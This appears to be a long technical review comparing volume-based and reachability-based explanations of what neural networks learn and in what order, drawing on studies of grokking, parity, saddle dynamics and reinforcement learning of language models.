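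They therefore used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count extremely rare states. Its goal is to find g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It begins with the same estimate of g for every combination and then repeats three steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Move to the new setting with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates, and otherwise stay.
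3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1, and record a visit to it.

If the new combination has an estimate 100 times as high as the current one, the walk accepts the move only once in 100 tries. Common combinations quickly acquire high estimates, which push the walk toward rare ones. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and clears the record of visits. Once f is very close to 1, the estimates show how common each combination is relative to the others. The largest run took 645 hours, even though Pakman and colleagues covered only a limited range of accuracies and split the work among several walks.

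Among weight settings that fit all the training images, the number of settings falls steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so a random one would almost certainly score close to it. The table compares this most common accuracy with the average accuracy after gradient descent on all the training images at once, for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. Each cell gives the percentage for random solutions first and gradient descent second.

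| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

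Gradient descent was more accurate in every comparison, but its lead was much smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base network on MNIST, the lead fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Between 300 and 600 examples, however, it grew for the deeper network on MNIST and grew slightly in three of the six comparisons with SGD, though accuracies also varied between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training matters most when data are scarce and that volume gradually becomes a better explanation as data increase.

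Error ratios support this conclusion less clearly than differences in accuracy do. A lead in accuracy has to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST, the base network's typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so random solutions were catching up there by either measure.

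Data size also cannot fully explain the earlier conflict. In Yang and colleagues' spiral task, random solutions beat SGD with only 40 training points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein's 32 images. But each point has only two coordinates, so 40 of them probably determine the right function much better than 32 images with hundreds of pixels each. The number of examples may matter less than how much they narrow down the possible functions. This would also fit Mingard and colleagues' result with random labels, where the training set was large but many functions had similar volumes.

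Random drawing should in any case improve with data, by an argument that Pakman and colleagues trace to recent papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and co-workers. Suppose the correct function has volume p. It fits every training set. A function that is wrong in a share ε of cases fits n random examples with a probability of only (1 − ε)^n, which is less than exp(−εn). All such functions together therefore keep an average volume of at most exp(−εn), and the correct function outweighs them once

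n > ln(1/p) / ε

by a comfortable margin. For p = 10^−30 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 690 examples. A function with a tiny volume can thus still win with a modest amount of data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. But gradient training may need fewer examples, and the argument does not predict how many.

These results are for networks with binary weights, and random drawing might do better or worse with continuous ones. Gradient descent cannot move smoothly between +1 and −1, so training instead adjusted a continuous copy of each weight and rounded it. The networks and training sets were also tiny by current standards, so extrapolating the trend to large language models would be a guess.

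### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume around one particular solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how far the weights can move in different directions before the network's outputs change by more than a small amount. This local volume leaves out distant weights that compute the same function, such as those with the units in another order. The original method often gives only a lower bound, and Scherlis and Belrose improve it with gradient information.

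They applied the method to models including Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. Local volume shrank as language models trained. It was also smaller around networks that fitted their training data but generalized badly. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but the larger volume around good solutions does not prove that training found them because of their volume. Something else about training could favour solutions that also happen to have a large local volume.

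Larger volume does not always mean better generalization, either. Networks trained on more data generalize better and also fit any smaller part of that data, yet training on the smaller part alone does not find them. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, explain this by volume. Among networks that fit the same small dataset, those trained on it alone occupy the most volume. This supports the frequency account, since volume predicts which solution training finds, but it is evidence against the idea that the largest regions hold the best solutions.

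### A case where random drawing must fail

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the volume hypothesis fails in one setting. They study matrix factorization, in which a network fills in the missing numbers of a table by expressing it as a product of matrices. The number of matrices corresponds to the network's depth, and their inner size to its width. If the width is large compared with the depth, random solutions do not generalize, and gradient descent is necessary.

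When a partly known table is modeled as the product of two very wide random matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms, and different entries are almost independent of one another. Keeping only the products that match the known entries therefore leaves the missing ones random. Gradient descent from small starting weights instead tends to build up a simple pattern that covers the whole table.

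Random drawing can work well even in very wide networks. The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used describes infinitely wide networks, and its average error on MNIST was below 2%. This is because random networks tend to give similar images similar outputs, so the training labels carry information about the test images. In a wide matrix product, by contrast, the known entries carry almost no information about the others. Alexander and colleagues conclude that even in simple models, whether gradient descent is necessary can depend on the balance between width and depth.

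### The same ending by different routes

Even if random drawing and training produce the same final functions equally often, this does not show which functions training reaches first. Random drawing produces a complete set of weights at once, whereas a network in training computes many different functions before it fits all the examples. Two training methods could end on the same functions equally often and still learn the parts of those functions in a different order, because the parts can grow at different speeds, as in the three-weight model.

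Mingard and colleagues nevertheless see a parallel with the arrival of the frequent. In most of their experiments, they stopped training after the first complete pass through the data that left the network with no training errors. The function they recorded was therefore one of the first to fit the data, and a long-run balance between noise and volume cannot explain why its probability matched its volume. They find the parallel intriguing but think it needs further study. The parallel covers only functions that fit the training data perfectly, and the experiments did not record which other functions the networks computed earlier.

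The route that training takes may also matter in its later stages. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that if SGD settles into a stable local distribution, that distribution resembles random drawing adjusted for how accessible different weights are. This adjustment plays a similar role to local frequency in RNA.

Some networks fit their training data long before they generalize. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this delay to the way a liquid that cools too quickly hardens into glass instead of a crystal. Gradient training can trap a network in solutions that fit the training data but do not generalize, although the solutions that generalize typically occupy more volume in weight space.

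## The order in which networks learn

Function volume predicted fairly well which functions Mingard and colleagues' digit classifiers ended up with, but that result does not establish the order in which a network learns.

On the frequency account, the network at every stage of training should most likely compute the function that occupies the largest volume of weight space at the current loss. High-volume functions should therefore come first, and functions with less volume should replace them only when they lower the loss. The robustness account is about access, which for networks means what the current weights can reach through small steps that each lower the loss. On this view, the function that grows fastest comes first, however little volume it has.

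Both accounts usually predict that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, because simple functions tend to have more volume and need fewer weights to grow. Experiments have found this order many times, but this finding does not help in choosing between the accounts. Experiments that change what can grow while keeping volume fixed are more useful, as are cases where a network learns a low-volume function first.

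### From saddle to saddle

The loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces these steps to saddle points. At a saddle point the slope of the loss is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss still falls in some directions. Training slows near a saddle point because the slopes are tiny, and then the network moves away along one of those directions.

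Many of these saddles are solutions of smaller networks. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution and then gains a second unit whose weights are all zero. The larger network computes the same function, and the slope of the loss is still zero in every direction. But the second unit could reduce the loss if its weights grew, so the old minimum has usually become a saddle.

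There are also sets of weights that training cannot leave once it is inside them. A unit with all its weights at exactly zero stays at zero, like b and c in the three-weight model, and two units with identical weights receive identical updates. Within such a set, the network behaves as if it had fewer units. Learning then proceeds in four steps:

1. Training starts with very small weights, near the saddle where no unit is active and the output is zero.
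2. All the weights grow slowly, but one unit, or one direction shared by all the units, grows faster than the rest.
3. When this part is large enough to affect the output, everything else is still close to zero. The network behaves as if it had one unit, and the loss drops until training nears the best one-unit solution.
4. That solution is a saddle too, so the loss stays almost level until another part has grown from near zero. Then the process repeats.

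In this theory, a simple function is one that needs few active units. For a network of ReLU units, this means a function with few kinks.

What grows fastest depends on the architecture. In linear networks, whose units have no activation function, it depends on the data. Each pattern that links inputs to outputs has a strength s, and the weights for it grow in proportion to exp(s × t). If they start at a small size ε and the patterns do not interfere with one another, a pattern affects the output after a time of roughly

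t ≈ ln(1/ε) / s

With ε = 0.001, the network learns a pattern of strength 1 in about 7 units of time and a pattern of strength 0.5 in about 14, which leaves a plateau of about 7 units between them. With ε = 0.1, the plateau is a third as long. If the two patterns are equally strong, the network learns them together, with no plateau.

In simplified attention layers, a unit's weights grow faster as they get larger. A basic model is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of the unit's weights. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. The first unit's lead has grown from 11% to twelvefold, whereas under exponential growth it would still be 11%. Plateaus therefore occur even when all the patterns in the data are equally strong. Adding units shortens the plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values are closer together. In fully connected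 linear networks, extra units make little difference.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues agreed with these predictions. Their analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks, although some deeper ones learned in similar stages. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't learn in such stages, and networks with the tanh activation function probably don't either.

Volume could explain why solutions with few active units come first. A unit contributes almost nothing if either its incoming or its outgoing weights are close to zero, so the other set of weights can vary freely. But volume cannot explain how long the plateaus last, because changing the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.1 changes the timing, and can remove the stages altogether, without changing any function's volume.

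### A step that training does not take

The frequency account has an exact form in Bayesian statistics, called the posterior. This is the distribution of weights you get by drawing weights at random and counting better-fitting ones more. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the posterior's behaviour with that of SGD in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to analyse by hand.

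The network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time. It must compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct all six. Its weights for each input form an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. When the polygon is a pentagon, the network represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth.

With n training examples, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest value of

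F ≈ n × L + λ × ln n + c

Here L is the loss, c is roughly constant, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the permitted difference from that solution's loss gets smaller. If the permitted difference becomes 100 times smaller, the volume becomes about 100^λ times smaller. A higher λ therefore means less volume and a more complex solution.

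| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output always zero | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, sixth output always at its average | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

As the number of examples n grows, the loss term outweighs the volume term, so the posterior should move from the first pentagon to the hexagon. The theory predicted this switch at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

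Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ rose with each drop, as expected if volume determined the order. But SGD never moved from a pentagon to the hexagon. When it left the first pentagon, it went to the second, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss. The likely reason is that moving to the hexagon would require the five arrows to move closer together to make room for a sixth, while moving to the second pentagon would leave them in place.

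Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior, but the reverse need not hold. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. If they are right, a transition can occur in training only if the balance of loss and volume favors it, and even then it may not occur.

### Textures before edges

Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes determine how strongly pairs of pixels are correlated, while the phases contain most of the information about edges. An image that combines the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph looks like a noisy picture of the bird.

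Networks learn to use amplitudes before phases. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of cotton from pictures of lace, and tested it on ordinary pictures and on pictures with phases swapped between the two classes. At first it did equally well on both, so it was using only amplitudes. Later its performance on the swapped pictures got worse, which means it had begun to use phases.

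This is one example of a broader pattern in which networks learn averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and then more complicated statistics. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that networks trained to remove noise from images also learn pairwise correlations before higher-order ones. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks simply learn whatever patterns occur most often in their data. That would not support the frequency account, which is about how many weight settings compute a function rather than how often a pattern occurs in the data.

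Ricci and colleagues also proved how slow learning from phases can be. When a single unit with N inputs sees a new example at every step, and the waves all have the same average strength, SGD learns nothing useful from substantially fewer than N³ examples. For a 16 by 16 pixel image, N is 256 and N³ is about 17 million. Learning is slow because the unit's weights initially overlap with the relevant directions by only about 1/√N, and the loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, so the slope is extremely small at the start.

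Random drawing would probably need far fewer examples. The share of weight settings with a substantial overlap shrinks exponentially with N, so its logarithm is proportional to N. By the formula for random drawing in the previous section, the number of examples needed should also be roughly proportional to N. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a function that makes no errors. Still, most of the difference between N and N³ seems to come from the difficulty of growing the right weights, which favours reachability as the explanation.

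Networks learn real images much faster than the theorem suggests. Low-frequency waves are much stronger than the rest in these images, and when Ricci and colleagues made all the waves equally strong, learning slowed considerably. When they gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, the network learned much sooner, even though the amplitudes no longer helped to tell the classes apart. A larger network trained on photographs behaved similarly. In simulations of a single unit, the strong waves first drew the weights into a small set of directions that included the useful ones, and the useless directions then faded. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed is then almost proportional to N.

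### Memorizing before generalizing

In 2022, Power and co-workers described networks that fitted their training data quickly but generalized only much later, a delay called grokking. A typical task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. The network trains on half of the 4,489 possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes later, which reverses the usual order. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) found that measures of complexity fell as the network began to generalize, which suggests that the simpler solution came second. The frequency account might still hold if memorizing solutions had more volume, so *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* measured the volumes in a small transformer, using a version of the Wang-Landau algorithm for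 continuous weights. On two tasks where grokking occurs, the solutions with the most volume at low training loss generalized far better than those the network passed through first. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) also describes the network as spending a long time in a low-volume region of memorizing solutions during training.

No barrier separated the memorizing region from the one it leads to. The loss did not have to rise along the path between them, and the path did not pass through a region with less volume. The delay apparently came from slow movement, because the slope of the loss almost vanishes once the network fits its training data. A population can also take a long time to leave a neutral plateau without a barrier in its way, but this is because the plateau is large, whereas the memorizing region is small compared with the region it leads to.

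The comparison with glass is based on this slow movement, and two further results support it. When the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights at a suitable value, the delay largely disappeared and training stayed close to the solutions with the most volume. They also built WanD, a training method that adds random motion and pushes the network away from levels of loss it has already visited. With WanD, the network generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with the standard method, AdamW, but almost without the memorizing phase. On a third, harder task, the trained networks never generalized, and neither did the solutions with the most volume.

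Varma and co-workers offer a rival explanation based on circuit efficiency, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out one method of solving the task. The memorizing circuit forms quickly, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a steady pressure toward smaller weights, then gradually shifts the network to the efficient circuit. When weight decay is weak, the time this shift takes is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay.

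Kumar and co-workers objected that some generalizing solutions have larger weights than memorizing ones, as WanD's solutions also did. The glass study addresses this by measuring efficiency by volume, because a solution that relies on few weights leaves the others free to vary. These results show that generalization does not require small weights, but not that volume causes the late shift under AdamW. WanD's random motion favours large volumes by design, while AdamW explicitly pushes weights to be small. The volume measurements also come from one-layer transformers on arithmetic tasks, within limits that the researchers set on the weights.

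Under both explanations, memorization comes before generalization. It comes first because it grows faster, although it occupies less volume in parameter space and fits the training data no better. Grokking is therefore clear evidence that reachability explains the order of learning, while the frequency account describes the end of training better than the beginning.

### Parity

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The rule is short, yet networks learn it late or not at all. This is compatible with the frequency account because a simple function can have a small volume, although simple functions tend to have large ones.

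Parity has very little volume in parameter space. Wide random networks usually give similar inputs the same label, whereas parity changes whenever a single bit is flipped, so a network must give different labels to the two strings in each of the 448 pairs of seven-bit strings that differ in one bit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that in transformers such functions occupy a vanishingly small region, which random starting weights almost always miss. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, for long inputs, weights near those that compute parity usually compute a different function, so these solutions sit in very steep minima.

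Late learning of parity therefore does not show which account is right, at least in transformers, because parity both has little volume and is hard to reach by small steps. A comparison between architectures gives the frequency account some support. According to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), parity is much more common among random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, than among random transformers, and LSTMs also learn it more easily.

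Volume does not explain some results on longer strings. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks, to find the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a string. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both learned the rule reliably for strings of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the MLP learned the rule for strings of up to 22 bits, but the transformer did worse. On 18-bit strings, the transformer's test accuracy fell from 76% with 8,000 examples to 50%, no better than guessing, with 80,000. With the larger set, it had not even begun to fit the training examples.

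More examples rule out other functions without changing parity's volume, so they could only help random drawing. The slowdown must therefore come from the training process. Paren suggests that more varied examples make the slope noisier and the relevant bits harder to find, but has not tested this. With ten times as many steps, the transformer did learn the 18-bit rule perfectly from 80,000 examples.

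Paren argues that the slowdown persists even when the number of steps grows in proportion to the data. For 22 bits, the transformer fitted 90% of 24,000 training examples but only 77% of 240,000. This comparison is less convincing because much of the 90% was memorization. On new strings, the network trained on more data did better, at 70% against 60%.

Paren also gave some examples the wrong label. Transformers coped with this better than MLPs, which tended to memorize the errors, but transformers had more trouble with long strings. Another test, like the race between p1 and p2, set a better solution against alternatives that were easier to find. The data contained five easy parities that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and one harder parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data but struggled to use the reliable parity once it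 spanned ten or more bits, except when the easy ones were as short as two bits. This result is compatible with either account, since the harder parity also has less volume.

### Fit against complexity

Networks can also do the reverse of grokking, first learning a general strategy and later replacing it with memorization. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that do this. In one of its tasks, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one, and all the training sequences come from a fixed collection of urns. With the memorizing strategy, the network identifies which of the known urns the balls came from. With the general strategy, it counts the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn. Memorizing predicts the training sequences better but requires the network to store every urn.

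Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a shift in the odds between these strategies:

ln(odds of memorizing) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. They fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained networks. Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler strategy has the advantage. If the number of urns is neither very small nor very large, the general strategy leads for a while, until enough evidence accumulates that memorizing fits better.

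With only these three fitted numbers per setting, the formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, including in conditions the researchers had not used for fitting. On a similar task with linear relationships, it explained 97% of the variation. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorization takes over rises more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term while ΔL stayed the same would quadruple that time.

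This is the best evidence here that a frequency-like rule can predict order. Apart from the correction β, the complexity term assumes that a strategy's prior probability halves with each additional bit. This resembles the relationship between volume and simplicity, but nobody measured the volume of either strategy. The exponent α also makes evidence count for less as training goes on, whereas a Bayesian posterior would weight every example equally. This exponent represents the speed of training, which volume alone does not determine. The formula also does not extend easily to grokking, where both solutions fit the training data and the more complex one still comes first.

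Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply a similar trade-off to the features that networks use. They start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data:

total length = length of the model + (number of examples × bits per label)

If one feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe than another but saves 0.2 bits per label, it should win once there are more than 5,000 examples.

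Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured pictures of digits, where the network had to classify each digit as small or large. The colour gave a simple but unreliable hint. In another version, small watermarks gave a very reliable hint, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use it. The theory predicted the number of examples at which networks would switch from colour to shape, or from shape to watermarks. Across all the versions, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With enough examples, networks switched from the shape of the digit to the watermarks, so more data did not always make them more dependable.

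This result is less informative about the order of learning than the correlation suggests. The researchers trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes instead of following one network over time. They also measured the length of a model by how many examples a network needs to learn it, so a function with a large volume that training can hardly reach would count as complex. Because the theory's definition of simplicity already includes ease of learning, its success in predicting which features networks use supports neither account over the other.

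Across these cases, volume often ranks the stages of learning correctly but does not predict how long they last, and in grokking it gets the order wrong:

| Case | What happens | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle-to-saddle learning | Few active units first | Both for the order, reachability for the timing |
| Polygons | Loss falls as complexity rises, but no pentagon becomes a hexagon | Frequency for the trend, reachability for the missing step |
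| Images | Amplitudes before phases | Reachability |
| Grokking | Memorizing before generalizing | Reachability for the order, frequency for the final solution |
| Parity | Late or never | Both for the lateness, reachability for the slowdown with more data |
| Urns and similar tasks | General strategy first, then memorizing | Frequency, with a fitted correction for training speed |
| Coloured digits | Simple features with little data, complex ones with more | Neither |

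## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning of language models

In supervised training, the examples contain the right answers, so the gradient of the loss can move the network toward an answer it has never given. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer the model never writes gets no score, however good it would have been. As in evolution, then, a good variant has to appear before it can be selected, and the answers the model might give are something like a population.

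Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining a language model to predict large amounts of text and, often, fine-tuning it on example answers. These earlier stages determine how often a behaviour occurs when reinforcement learning begins. This starting probability is roughly analogous to local frequency in evolution.

### A rare behaviour against a common default

A policy gives the probability of each behaviour. In the simplest kind, called a softmax policy, each behaviour i has an adjustable score θ_i, and its probability is

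p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

The plain policy gradient moves the scores in the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. For a softmax policy, as Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* derives, this means

dθ_i/dt = p_i × (r_i − average reward)

where r_i is the reward for behaviour i. The factor p_i is there because the model tries behaviour i in only that share of its samples.

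Suppose that a model nearly always shows a default behaviour with reward 0, and with a small probability p shows another behaviour with reward Δ. The average reward is p × Δ, so the score of the new behaviour rises at a rate of Δ × p × (1 − p), and the score of the default falls at the same rate. The logarithm of the odds between them, x = ln(p / (1 − p)), therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2Δ × p × (1 − p)

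A small change in x changes p by p × (1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = 2Δ × p² × (1 − p)²

While p is small, 1/p falls by 2Δ per unit of time, so the behaviour becomes common after a time of about 1/(2Δp₀), where p₀ is the starting value of p.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than the scores. This removes the factor 2p(1 − p) and leaves dx/dt = Δ, which is also the equation for a variant spreading through a large population with advantage Δ. The behaviour then becomes common after a time of about ln(1/p)/Δ.

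| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability p | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Reward advantage Δ | 0.2 | 1 |
| Time under the plain gradient | about 250 | about 50,000 |
| Time under the natural gradient | about 23 | about 12 |
| Average number of samples until it first appears | 100 | 100,000 |

The two methods measure time in different units, so only the comparison between A and B within each method is meaningful. The frequent behaviour wins under the plain gradient, and the better behaviour wins under the natural gradient.

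Under the plain gradient, the behaviour with the larger p × Δ becomes common first. The race between two RNA shapes depended on the same kind of product, arrival rate times advantage. B is a thousand times as rare as A, so it would need a thousand times A's advantage to match A's product, but it has only five times. Rewards also usually have an upper limit. If the limit is 1, a behaviour with a starting probability below 0.002 cannot become common before A.

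These times are for each behaviour competing alone against the default. If A and B compete in the same model, A still becomes common after a few hundred units of time, but B needs about 5 million instead of 50,000. A's score keeps rising while the last of the default disappears, which pushes B's probability below a thirtieth of its starting value before B's higher reward reverses the decline. The best behaviour always wins eventually in this model, as Geodesic notes, but that may happen long after any real training run has stopped.

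The equations also use the exact average reward of every behaviour, whereas real training estimates it from samples. If a batch contains no example of B, B's score does not change. In a run with 12,800 samples, B has only about a 12% chance of appearing even once. The natural gradient can compensate for the slow growth of a rare behaviour, but only after the model has sampled it.

Under the plain gradient, a rare behaviour also seems to spread suddenly. With p = 0.005 and Δ = 1, the wait is about 100 units of time. After 50 units p is still only 1%, and after 90 it is about 5%. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described something similar in a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%. Averaging over dozens of tasks smooths out these jumps.

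### Slopes in a real model

A language model doesn't have a separate score for each behaviour. Its behaviours share the same weights, so a step that makes one of them more likely changes others too. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) works out what this means at the very start of training. Take any measurable feature z of the answers, such as their length. Its covariance with reward, and the speed at which plain gradient training begins to change it, are

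covariance of z and reward = Σ z_k × r_k + remainder

initial change in z = Σ μ_k × z_k × r_k

The sums run over directions in weight space. z_k and r_k measure how strongly the feature and the reward depend on direction k, and μ_k measures how much a small step in that direction changes the model's probabilities. The remainder is the part of the covariance that no change of the weights can act on.

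In the model with two behaviours there is only one such direction, and its μ is 2p(1 − p), so only rarity makes a behaviour slow to grow. In a language model, μ_k also depends on the pretrained weights, so two behaviours with the same frequency and the same reward can spread at different speeds. The frequency account leaves out this difference in reachability. *Steepest Paths First* compares the second equation with the Lande equation, where the population's variation has the same role as μ_k. The natural gradient cancels μ_k and so removes the difference, at least for the first step.

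Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow another equation from evolutionary biology. They treat a model's possible answers as a population and ask how the average level of some trait changes in one training step. If ω is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before, and s is how strongly the answer shows the trait, then

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

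This is the Price equation, which has a second term if the step can change how much of the trait a given answer shows. That can happen with traits that researchers measure inside the network, but not with traits of the text itself. If no answer shows the trait, s is zero for every answer, so the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread.

A trait that isn't rewarded can still spread if it tends to occur in answers that are. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, after the way a harmless mutation can spread because it shares a genome with a beneficial one. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to occur in better answers and less common when it tended to occur in worse ones.

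The researchers then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, using 100 updates with 128 answers each. The prompts included a suggested answer that was right in 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. On 512 other questions, they measured how far a wrong suggestion swayed the model. Changes in this effect closely matched the covariances. Because the Price equation is true by definition, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Calculating ω requires the probabilities after the step, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened. The experiment shows that researchers can track such traits from a limited number of samples, but not how much the traits' starting frequency matters.

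### Amplifying what the model already does

If a behaviour has to occur before training can reward it, reinforcement learning should mostly make a model do more often what it could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solved at least once. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. Six popular training methods gave similar results.

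Training can narrow the range of problems a model solves. If the only correct approach to a problem has a probability of 0.001 on each attempt, a model finds it within a thousand attempts 63% of the time. If training favours another approach that works on most problems and lowers the probability of this one to 0.00001, that figure falls to 1%. B becomes less likely in the same way as A takes over. In the discussion with Patel, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described a similar loss of variety in writing, where models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same themes and character names.

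*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds a similar pattern in released models. It compares versions from before and after reinforcement learning, in twenty pairs of models that reason at length before they answer, under a limit on how much text they may write. After training, the models more often reach an answer within the limit and are correct more consistently, but they seldom gain the ability to solve new kinds of problems.

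Still, "already in the base model" is a matter of degree. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, including a proof of every provable theorem. The size of that probability matters in practice, because a test with a limited number of attempts can detect a text with a probability of 1 in 1,000 but not one with a probability of 1 in 10^50.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) directly varies the starting frequency of a behaviour. Its models learned from a collection of games in which a key usually works but the evidence sometimes favours switching to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the collection showed the switch, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of samples learned to make it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the preference for the key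 and made the models perform worse. This is close to a direct test of the frequency account, and the results support it.

But one run contains a clear exception, in which the model never tried the hammer on one of the games' rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. In general, how often a model tried the hammer at a given decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the run as a whole improved mattered much more. Trying the hammer at some decisions evidently taught the model a general habit of switching, which carried over to other decisions through the shared weights. Starting frequency therefore has to be measured for the habit as a whole, rather than for each case where it might apply. On an RNA map, by contrast, a strand that reaches one new shape does not thereby reach others.

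Developers can also make a rare behaviour easier to find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that training on tasks in a suitable order can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, the whole solution would appear once in 100,000 samples. But if easier tasks first rewarded each step separately, each correct step would appear once in ten samples. The path to Dawkins's beetle-like biomorph similarly depended on useful intermediate forms.

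Another method is distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could add new patterns of reasoning. The softmax model suggests why. If every training example shows behaviour i, supervised training changes its score at the rate

dθ_i/dt = 1 − p_i

The factor p_i drops out because the examples contain the behaviour whether or not the model would have produced it. B then becomes common after about 6 units of time and A after about 3, so a thousandfold difference in frequency leads to only about a twofold difference in time.

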